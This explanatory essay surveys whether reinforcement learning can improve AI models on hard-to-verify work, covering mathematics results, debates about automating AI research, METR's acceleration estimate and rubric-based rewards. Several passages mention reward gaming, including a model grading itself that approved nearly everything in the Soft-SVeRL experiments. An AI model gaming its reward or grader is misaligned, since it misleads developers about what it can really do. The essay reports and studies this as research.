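Sceptics questioned whether Olympiad proofs are hard to verify. In an online discussion of the result, one argued that a program can, in principle, check any proof once someone translates it into a formal language. Training might therefore have exploited a property that most work lacks, perhaps by building something like a proof checker into the model. The critic added that specialised systems had already solved many Olympiad problems, so solving them does not require general intelligence. The critic would have found an agent that did well in messy real-world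 conditions more convincing.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Brown had meant "substantially harder to verify" than a task with a numerical answer. A program can check numerical answers millions of times during training, but it could not check prose proofs that way. Greenblatt thought that "hours" probably overstated the time needed to grade an Olympiad proof. He had no strong view on whether the method would work for other tasks that experts can grade in a few hours with high agreement.

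The critic was right that a mechanical check exists in principle, but RL requires a check that is practical for a developer to run on every attempt. Translating a prose proof into a formal language was slow, skilled work in 2025, so Greenblatt's reading better describes the problem the team faced.

Prose proofs in research mathematics can be hard to check. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten unpublished problems from their own research. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that publicly available models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two passed expert review. OpenAI tried the problems with a model still in training. Without an easy and reliable way to check the proofs, it had to estimate how many were correct. It said five were likely correct in one statement and six in another, and mathematicians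 found possible gaps in at least one of the six.

Mathematical proofs have become much easier to check formally since 2025. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model had settled ten open research problems. According to the company's statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model first found the arguments and then translated each into Lean, a formal language. Developers can now build formal checks into training, so later successes in mathematics are weaker evidence about hard-to-verify tasks.

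Even so, a formal check covers only the formal text. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the paper with the computer-checked Lean version of OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the Lean version did not correspond to the argument in the paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean version accurately reflects a solution. OpenAI said its models might have come up with two distinct proofs.

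The Olympiad result therefore suggests that training can improve work that takes an expert a long time to grade, at least when experts agree on the grade. Alexander Wei gave this as a reason for choosing mathematics, telling Scientific American that readers agree on a proof more easily than on a poem. The result counts against the idea that RL works only with exact checks, but it provides little evidence about whether training can improve work on which experts often disagree, such as research plans and Karpathy's examples of strategy and creative work.

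### What happened to the techniques

The most direct test would compare two otherwise similar models, one trained with the new techniques and one without, on tasks outside mathematics. Outsiders can't make that comparison. Hsu said in 2025 that the techniques were not in GPT-5 but that the team hoped to add them to future models. Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, later promised a "much better version" of the Olympiad model within months but cautioned that it would fix only some of language models' limitations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. OpenAI does not appear to have said since then which released model uses the techniques.

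The use of long thinking and many agents is easier to trace. In *Noam Brown* (2026), an interview with Patel, Brown described running agents in parallel as a way to give a problem more thought without waiting years for the answer. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, and they produced 130 billion tokens, about 13 million each. Brown said OpenAI still lacked good science on how well this scales.

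Progress in mathematics since the Olympiad has been much faster than the team expected. In 2025 Alexander Wei compared the 1.5 hours a contestant has for each problem with the roughly 1,500 hours behind a research breakthrough. That thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which would take almost six years at one doubling every seven months, the long-run pace Kwa and colleagues found for software tasks, or nearly three years at the pace since o1, one doubling every 3.4 months.

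Wei called the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes, "still very far away". OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution about 14 months after the Olympiad, and another of its models had already disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026. The mathematician Junehyuk Jung made a closer prediction in July 2025, suggesting that mathematicians were less than a year from using AI to solve open research problems, according to a report carried by the South China Morning Post.

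These successes don't mean that models have a 1,500-hour time horizon, because OpenAI chose which results to announce from the problems its models solved. Brown said the team behind the ten Astra results had also tried other major problems without success. But the successes did not always take much computing power. The average result in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) used the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

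Other companies have caught up on the Olympiad. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that systems from Huawei and from Xiaohongshu, the company behind the RedNote app, earned perfect scores from the official graders at the 2026 contest. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. An investor also reported perfect scores for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and two other companies, but agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded that test. The spread of this skill suggests that writing proofs did not depend on one laboratory's secret, which supports the engineering view, at least for mathematics.

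The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that the pattern extends further. In Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, he compared OpenAI to a drunk who looks for lost keys under the streetlight, because its most impressive results come from a few areas that suit the technology. Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. He says in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* that the company's training methods are not specific to mathematics, so progress in other sciences should follow. But a general method still needs a reward in each new field, and the results above, which are all in mathematics, don't show whether one can be found elsewhere.

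### Amodei's argument from breadth

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects models trained on a wide enough range of tasks to become good at tasks outside that range, including those that nobody can check. If he is right, developers would not need a grader for every kind of work.

Amodei explained this in *Dario Amodei*, an interview with Patel from February 2026, by comparing RL with the history of pre-training. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow body of mostly literary text, and improvement on that text did little for other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and began to handle tasks that were not in its training data, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by roughly working out the relationship between them. Amodei said RL is broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He also said that performance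 on a wide variety of RL tasks, not only mathematics, rises by a similar amount each time training grows by the same factor.

The comparison with pre-training is weaker for hard-to-verify tasks. In pre-training, developers can score a model's predictions on any document, because the text contains the actual next word. Broadening the data therefore gave GPT-2 direct practice on novels, business plans and scientific papers. Broadening RL adds only tasks for which somebody has a grader, and the steady gains Amodei describes are also on tasks that developers can score. The argument extends to other tasks only if skill carries over from graded work to ungraded work, which is a bigger step than from one kind of text to another.

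Amodei said that Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" of this kind, but gave no measurements in that exchange. Amodei nevertheless gave a 90% chance that within ten years there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a very large number of AI systems working at the level of top human experts. About half of the remaining 10% was for shocks such as a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories. The other half was mainly for tasks that nobody can verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. If we set the shocks aside, Amodei was about 95% confident (90 out of 95) that hard-to-verify tasks would not prevent this outcome.

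Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, mostly agrees about generalisation, but says models do less well on tasks unlike those they trained on. He adds that more work is verifiable than people think, if you count the parts of a task and the ways they combine. In a Mars mission, for example, engineers can simulate the trajectory, test the engines and check that the fuel and food will last. They can't easily check whether they have overlooked something, or whether the mission is the right one to fly. *OSWorld 2.0* found the same kind of gap between steps and whole tasks on a much smaller scale.

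Patel asked why Amodei distinguished verifiable work from other work if models really generalised, since people become good at both. Amodei replied that the difference was a matter of degree, and that in the pessimistic case models would master all verifiable work and much, but not all, of the rest. Amodei saw no such doubt about programming and forecast that models would do the whole job within one or two years. Patel objected that software engineers also do work that is hard to verify, such as writing long memos about a product's direction. Amodei answered that such memos were part of running a company rather than of software engineering, but accepted that engineers also have to write design documents.

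## The view that easy-to-verify work is enough to automate AI research

A forecaster can doubt that models will soon write good strategy memos and still expect very capable AI within a few years. The argument is that AI research has measurable goals, and models that got good enough at meeting them would find better ways to train AI. The better training would then remove the limits that hold models back in other work. AI research would therefore be automated before models mastered most hard-to-verify work.

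In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that easy-to-verify work is enough to automate AI research, although he stressed earlier in the year that RL is poorly suited to scientific discovery. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Previously, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away.

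Patel doesn't think current models are close to general ability. In a follow-up discussion, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says they are worse than people at almost everything, and GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't edit his videos. GPT-6 is still far better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, and Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made between those two models. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so he is forecasting roughly a sixfold speed-up.

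### The mathematics results of 2026

Progress in mathematics did the most to change Patel's mind. He says language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and three years later they were solving problems that specialists had worked on for decades.

After a run of results on minor conjectures early in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known one in May, Erdős's 1946 conjecture on the unit distance problem. The problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A hundred points in a ten-by-ten grid, for example, give 180 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI followed with ten further results in August and its Navier–Stokes solution in September.

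The Navier–Stokes question is whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly always stays smooth, or whether the equations can "blow up" and produce infinite speeds. OpenAI's agents proved that blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof that it can happen with no outside force, also with a great deal of help from AI. Live Science reported in September that Buckmaster believes OpenAI adopted its method after hearing of the pair's unpublished work, and that OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied more of the direction than one would assume from the 88-hour run.

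Both questions were long-standing, and the answer to each was a construction with a stated property. One was an arrangement of points with too many unit distances, and the other was a flow that blows up. Patel describes the models' strength as extreme persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. He accepts that they have made more progress in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to check, such as finding counterexamples, than in inventing new theories.

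In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, published about two weeks before the Navier–Stokes solution, Ord argues that proof is only one part of mathematics and not the most important. Mathematicians also have to decide what to prove. More possible statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never get to the unit distance problem by working through them all. Ord ranks opening new fields above choosing questions, because a new field such as probability theory lets people ask questions that nobody could previously have written down.

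Ord also tries to measure how much of the work is in asking the question. If a theorem takes 300 bits of information to state, the matching yes-or-no question already contains 299 of them, and the answer supplies only the last one. A good question therefore carries a lot of information, but counting bits doesn't measure the effort needed to answer it. Anyone could look up the Navier–Stokes question, but OpenAI still needed thousands of agents to settle it.

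Ord's more practical point is that nobody has a good benchmark for asking mathematical questions, so developers have no reward for training models to do it. A model would have to pick up the skill from reading mathematics or from learning to prove things. Ord says there is very little evidence either way on whether models have done so, and he allows that AI may quickly take over this work too.

Patel quotes Ord and counters that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions. This argument works only if AI research resembles the part of mathematics that models have mastered.

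### Whether AI research is mostly search

Patel thinks the resemblance is close. Mathematicians value most theorems for the understanding they bring, so the invention of group theory matters far more than the exact answer to the unit distance problem. AI companies care more about whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or the model smarter than about why it works, and will use one that nobody can explain. Working through random conjectures would do little for mathematics, but Patel thinks the equivalent in machine learning would be enormously valuable.

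Ord's argument about questions is somewhat weaker for AI research. A mathematician has to find a question worth asking, but an AI researcher can always ask whether a change to a training recipe improves the result for a given amount of computing. The answer is also a number, so a search can build on small gains without needing a complete success.

Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind current language models, published in 2017. Many people in the field had already noticed the benefits of attention, a mechanism that lets a network draw on the relevant parts of a text. Attention made training easier to spread across chips and carried information over longer passages. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks someone could have combined the existing ideas into a transformer two years earlier.

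The example relies on hindsight. Researchers in 2015 had many other promising pieces to combine, and we don't know how many combinations a search would have tried before finding the transformer. A small experiment also might not have singled it out, since much of the transformer's value lay in how well it worked at large scale.

Experiments also cost money. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but checking a training recipe means training a model. DeepSeek used about 5.3 million graded attempts to train R1-Zero. The same number of experiments would cost $530 million if each one needed $100 of computing. A model that already had good research judgment would need far fewer attempts, but developers would first need a way to train that judgment.

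On a research task that is easy to score exactly, progress has been as fast as Patel's argument would suggest. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make some training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic also reported that Claude's success rate on its hardest and least-specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, so the gains weren't confined to tasks with a precise target.

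Agents did much worse when they had to find the target themselves. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based at Princeton gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The original researchers rejected both papers the agents wrote. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. A company also doesn't need its agents to write publishable papers if they can find improvements that work. But the agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day, which would also hurt a search for better training methods.

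### Wu's objection and the proposed measures

If AI research is a search for higher scores, someone has to decide what to score. Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had overlooked this step, writing that "climbing a metric involves defining it". Wu argues that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into formal ones that a system can pursue without gaming them. That work requires data and training environments, which Wu thinks Patel assumed AI would supply.

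Patel answers that AI research already has suitable measures. The one he puts first is the loss on held-out text, meaning text that developers have kept out of the training data. The model reads the text and predicts each token in turn:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69. If the text is new to the model, it can lower its loss only by predicting better. This is a strong reply to Wu for pre-training, because the loss is exact, hard to fake and takes little compute to measure.

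Held-out loss still depends on which text someone chooses to test on. Suppose one way of filtering the training data keeps encyclopaedia articles and another keeps forum posts. A model trained on the articles will probably do better on held-out articles, and one trained on the posts will probably do better on held-out posts, so the choice of test text largely determines which filter looks better. Held-out loss also doesn't measure most of what RL adds later, such as the habit of rechecking an answer.

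Patel also proposes measuring how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. Current models do this much worse than people, so the test targets a real weakness. The measure could be the hours of play a system needs to reach an average person's score. But developers who wanted a better result would train on thousands of games, and somebody would then have to keep inventing new ones and judging whether they were different enough from those used in training.

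He also suggests training a model only on writing from before 1700 and seeing how quickly it arrives at general relativity. A success would be very hard to dismiss, but the test would give researchers almost no guidance, because every system would fail until one succeeded. Writing from before 1700 also lacks the anomaly in Mercury's orbit and the geometry of curved space, both of which Einstein used.

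Patel doesn't need any one of these measures to be perfect. He argues that a real improvement in learning shows up on many of them at once, so comparing them would expose a change that merely exploited one test. This comparison makes gaming harder, but it works better for general methods than for the many separate environments that developers use to train particular skills.

The other half of Wu's objection concerns those environments. Patel replies with a study that he and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, ran on public pre-training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, which requires expertise in machine learning but not in medicine or law. If AI can do machine-learning research, it can presumably improve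 the data too.

The study covers pre-training, but Wu's point about environments applies mostly to RL, where the evidence is less favourable to Patel. OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 29% of the tasks that required building environments for training or evaluating models, one of their worst results, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

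### What METR found at Anthropic

Patel also relies on evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews with key employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

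The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration, a very uncertain estimate, to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the causes are additive, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it the index would have risen about 1.18 times as fast as before.

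The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

METR says its estimate might be too low for several reasons, including further automation of research tasks. It says the estimate might also be too high, because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow and the index concentrates on verifiable tasks. METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader and less well-specified work. The assessment is therefore good evidence that AI can speed up research that improves benchmark scores, but much weaker evidence that this research also improves models at everything else, as Patel's forecast requires.

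Outsiders can't check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

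Critics also disputed what the doubling means. The writer of the newsletter Hyperdimensional, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, suspects that human researchers usually specified the well-specified tasks, following goals set by human managers. If so, AI has become a major input to its own development, as iron tools once helped people make more iron, but hasn't begun to plan its successor. The same writer points out that METR ruled out only training compute as the cause. Anthropic's agents also need computing power to write code and analyse experiments, and AI companies have enormously expanded the supply for such work since the earlier period. Part of the apparent gain from smarter models may therefore come from spending more on running them.

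Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates than METR did. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, but they could be roughly right without contradicting the overall doubling. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor k and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by

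1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If k is 12, the overall pace doubles when AI has sped up about 55% of the work. If AI then did that 55% instantly, the overall speed-up would be only about 2.2 times, because people would still do the other 45% at their old pace.

By the same formula, Patel's sixfold speed-up would require AI to speed up about 91% of the work with k at 12, and at least 83% even if AI worked instantly. In practice, a research team can rearrange its work to rely less on whatever is slow, but a fairly small amount of work that models can't do would still be enough to rule out the pace Patel expects. OpenAI raised the same possibility in September, when it reported that its researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

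### Success rates inside OpenAI

If easy-to-verify work is what AI can automate, agents should do best on the research tasks that are easiest to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, allows a rough test because it reports how often agents completed different kinds of work on their own. The table adds two figures from iXBT's account of the report. The last column is a rough judgement of how someone could check each kind of work.

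| Kind of work | Estimated success | How someone could check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | compare the agent's alerts with what happened in the run |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | ask an expert, or try the answer out |
| Launching training runs | 35% | see whether the run starts and behaves as intended |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | run them, though a flaw in the scoring may stay hidden |
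| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% | run tests and measure speed |

The order does not match how easy the tasks are to check. Code that serves models to users is among the easiest, since tests can show whether it works and how fast it runs, yet agents did worst on it. OpenAI's broader categories show a similar pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

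Differences in difficulty probably explain part of this. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system where many things must work at once, while a question may need only a one-paragraph answer. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they may hand over hard code but keep hard questions for themselves.

The success rates for hard-to-verify work could also be too high because people may miss failures. Code that crashes has plainly failed, but a weak summary or a subtly wrong analysis may pass as a success. TechRadar mentions that work agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct.

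These figures are a problem for the simple version of the view, because a good check makes it possible to train a model on a task but doesn't guarantee that the model can do it yet. The figures don't refute Patel, because developers can train agents on serving code, and the agents may improve at it quickly.

The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the odds of success on the longer tasks, which rose from about 0.15 to 0.54, kept multiplying at that rate, the agents would reach 80% success on them around September 2027. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas*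 also reports this warning.

The futurist Ramez Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's earlier figures. Over the first seven months of 2026, its agents reached 80% success only on research tasks of about 15 minutes. Benchmark scores would have suggested about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Naam grants that the benchmark tasks differ from the research tasks. He argues that fully automated research would require agents to complete many tasks in sequence over weeks or months, and that they aren't close to reliable enough.

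Success rates on longer tasks are higher than that argument might lead us to expect. If agents succeeded at each 15-minute stretch 80% of the time, independently of the others, they would complete a three-hour task, which has 12 stretches, only 7% of the time. OpenAI's rate for tasks of two to four hours was already 23% in March. If the two reports measure success similarly, agents must be recovering from some of their mistakes, or long tasks must contain many easy stretches.

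The report's evidence on the source of new ideas gives Patel's argument weaker support. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said that an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited every idea to people. The change in pre-training fits Patel's argument, since pre-training has the cleanest measure of success, but the evidence for it comes from the recollections of a few people.

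Anthropic also reports that a person was involved in all the AI research and development work it measured at the company. Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic uses "led" to mean that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised.

### From automated research to everything else

If AI takes over AI research, general AI will follow only if the improvements it finds also help with work that nobody can score. Patel expects they will, because past breakthroughs proved useful well beyond their original purpose. Researchers developed the transformer to improve machine translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. Researchers first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them for many other tasks.

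In both cases, though, the new fields already had data or graders for models to learn from. A better training method wouldn't by itself provide a way to judge which of two business plans was wiser.

Automated research might, however, find a way for models to learn from a handful of cases, which would make the shortage of graded attempts matter much less. The test with an unseen video game would measure this kind of progress with an exact score. This is probably the most plausible route from easy-to-verify research to hard-to-verify skill, but it assumes that a method that helps models learn games quickly would also help them learn from a few messy cases with unclear results.

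Naam doubts that the feedback from better AI to faster research would be strong enough to sustain itself. He estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. Otherwise, each round of improvement would speed up the next by less and less. He still expects superhuman AI in highly verifiable fields, and very fast progress by the standards of other technologies.

Some feedback would stay slow no matter how well models learned. If it takes three years to find out whether a research direction is worthwhile, it would still take three years, though many copies of a model could each pursue a different direction and pool what they learned.

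## Whether a usable reward can be built without an exact check

Forecasters disagree about whether RL will extend to hard-to-verify work, starting with whether usable graders can be built for it. RL learns from differences between attempts' scores, so it doesn't need a perfect grader. A grader is usable if it generally ranks better attempts above worse ones and is practical to run hundreds of thousands of times. It also has to keep ranking them correctly as the model learns what scores well.

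Researchers have published several ways to build such a grader since 2025. Most of their experiments use small open models (2 to 35 billion parameters), so they are better evidence that a method works at all than of its limits.

### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric reward replaces one hard judgement with several easier ones. Someone, usually a language model with a good answer to hand, writes a list of criteria for each task. Another model, the judge, reads an attempt and decides whether it meets each criterion. A program then combines the verdicts:

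reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that RLVR is a special case of this formula, with a single criterion that a program can check. One of the paper's medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard medical formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. The table below shortens five criteria from the paper's rubric and keeps its weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The four answers in the table are invented.

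| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Recommends about 150 units at first | 1.0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Says the blood test shows severe acidosis | 0.3 | no | no | yes | no |
| Warns against correcting too fast | 0.9 | no | yes | yes | no |
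| **Reward** | 3.9 in all | 0.26 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| **Advantage** | | −1.31 | +0.21 | +1.45 | −0.36 |

An all-or-nothing grader would give A, B and D the same zero. If C were missing from the group, the model would learn nothing from it, whereas the rubric would still rank the other three. But partial credit can also reinforce a wrong answer. Answer A recommends the full 780 units and still gets a quarter of the reward, so if every other answer in the group scored zero, training would push the model towards it.

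Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. They tested it on 1,000 others. Qwen scored 35.9% when trained on rubrics that a model had written with access to a reference answer, and about the same, 34.8%, when trained on the doctors' own rubrics. It scored only 32.0% with rubrics that a model had written without the reference answer, and 23.9% with a judge that simply rated each response from 1 to 10. Much of the benefit therefore came from expert knowledge in the reference answers, which the rubrics put into a form the judge could use.

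The weights mattered less than the formula suggests, since the most successful version skipped the weighted sum, showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single mark. In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and the medical test, so part of the gain may reflect its preferences. A separate run on science questions partly eases this concern. It improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with an exact answer key, by up to 7% relative to training with the plain 1-to-10 judge.

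In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) measured how much less a model improves when it is trained with a checklist instead of an exact check. They chose tasks where a program can confirm that a response follows its instructions, such as using three bullet points and avoiding a certain word. During training, they replaced the program with a checklist written by DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, judged each item. The reward was the share of items met. Cohere's Command R7B rose from 73.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, a test of 541 such prompts. Training with the exact check took it to 88.9%, so the checklist produced about three-quarters of the exact check's gain (11.1 points out of 15.0).

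Some shorter runs separate the effect of the checklist from that of the judge.

| Checklist | Judge | IFEval score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | none | 73.9% |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | the untrained Command R7B | 73.8% |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-120B | 84.0% |
| The true list of constraints | GPT-OSS-120B | 86.6% |
| The true list of constraints | exact program | 87.2% |

With the stronger judge, the flawed checklist caused a loss of 2.6 points, while flawed judging caused a loss of only 0.6. Writing down what a good answer requires was therefore the larger problem, even though the prompts stated their requirements explicitly. This problem is probably much bigger in work such as strategy, where people find it hard to say what they want.

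A model did not improve when trained with a judge no better than itself. This matters at the frontier, where no stronger judge exists. Dash and colleagues also had the model judge itself during training, and it approved almost everything until they added safeguards. With the safeguards, it reached 77.0%, a gain of about three points.

The judge doesn't have to be stronger than the model if it has information the model lacks. The checklists in *Soft-SVeRL* only restated the prompt. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) gave the judge information from published research and used that judge to train a model to write research plans. Research plans are a much harder test, because the only exact way to check one is to carry out the research.

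For each of 6,872 machine-learning papers, a language model extracted the problem the researchers faced and drafted criteria that any good plan should meet. Another model selected the ten best criteria. The model in training, Qwen3-30B, was given only the problem and wrote a plan of up to 750 words. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan against the ten criteria and checked each part against seven general guidelines, such as giving specific detail and overlooking no flaws. The reward was the share of criteria that the plan met without breaking a guideline.

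Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans the model wrote before and after training. Three experts looked at each of 100 problems and had 45 minutes per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. They usually thought the trained model's plans were sounder (72.5%) and more likely to lead to good results (73.4%), but preferred them only 36.4% of the time for feasibility and 43.7% for clarity.

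This is good evidence that RL can improve work that no program can grade, but the gain was modest and nobody carried out the plans. People also supplied the problems, and Goel and colleagues deliberately left judgements of novelty and value to human researchers, so the study covers how to investigate a question but not how to choose one. Criteria taken from a finished paper may also favour the approach its researchers took, so a plan with a better approach could lose marks.

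The study also tested imitation, Karpathy's alternative for such tasks. Training a smaller model on model-written summaries of the papers' solutions cut the share of criteria it met from 12.0% to 3.4%, while RL raised it to 29.7%. But the summaries were vague and met only 24.1% of the criteria, so better examples might have worked better.

### The probability of a known good answer

Developers can also do without a judge if they have one good answer to each question. They measure how likely the model thinks that answer is after it has reasoned about the question. In the version that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call VeriFree, the model reads a question x and writes its reasoning z. The training program removes the model's own answer, inserts the reference answer y* and reads off its probability:

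reward = P(y* | x, z)

Suppose the model, after its reasoning, has a 30% chance of giving the right answer. If there is only one correct wording, an exact check would give a reward of 1 about 30% of the time and 0 otherwise. VeriFree gives 0.3 every time, which has the same average but less noise. Scoring is also fast, because the model processes the reference answer in one pass instead of generating an answer token by token.

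Zhou and colleagues used VeriFree to train Alibaba's Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many fields. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to chemistry, rose from 59.8% to 67.2%. It reached 65.9% when a separate model checked its answers during training. The difference is small, but VeriFree didn't need the second model.

Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.0000000007. One unlikely word can also dominate the product.

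Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, take the average of the token probabilities instead. They compare an answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with one whose tokens have 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The product rises fivefold, from 0.0063 to 0.0315, while the average barely moves, from 0.537 to 0.550. They also subtract the score that the reference answer gets when the model doesn't reason at all, because some answers are easy to guess:

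reward = average token probability with reasoning − average token probability without it

A negative result counts as zero. If the average is 0.55 with reasoning and 0.40 without, the reward is 0.15.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions from outside mathematics. Its average score on four general tests rose from 44.9% to 56.1%, compared with 54.7% for training with a rule-based check and 54.8% with a specially trained checking model. The rule-based check did poorly outside mathematics because it often rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. On a small sample of general questions whose answers people had marked, the check was only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

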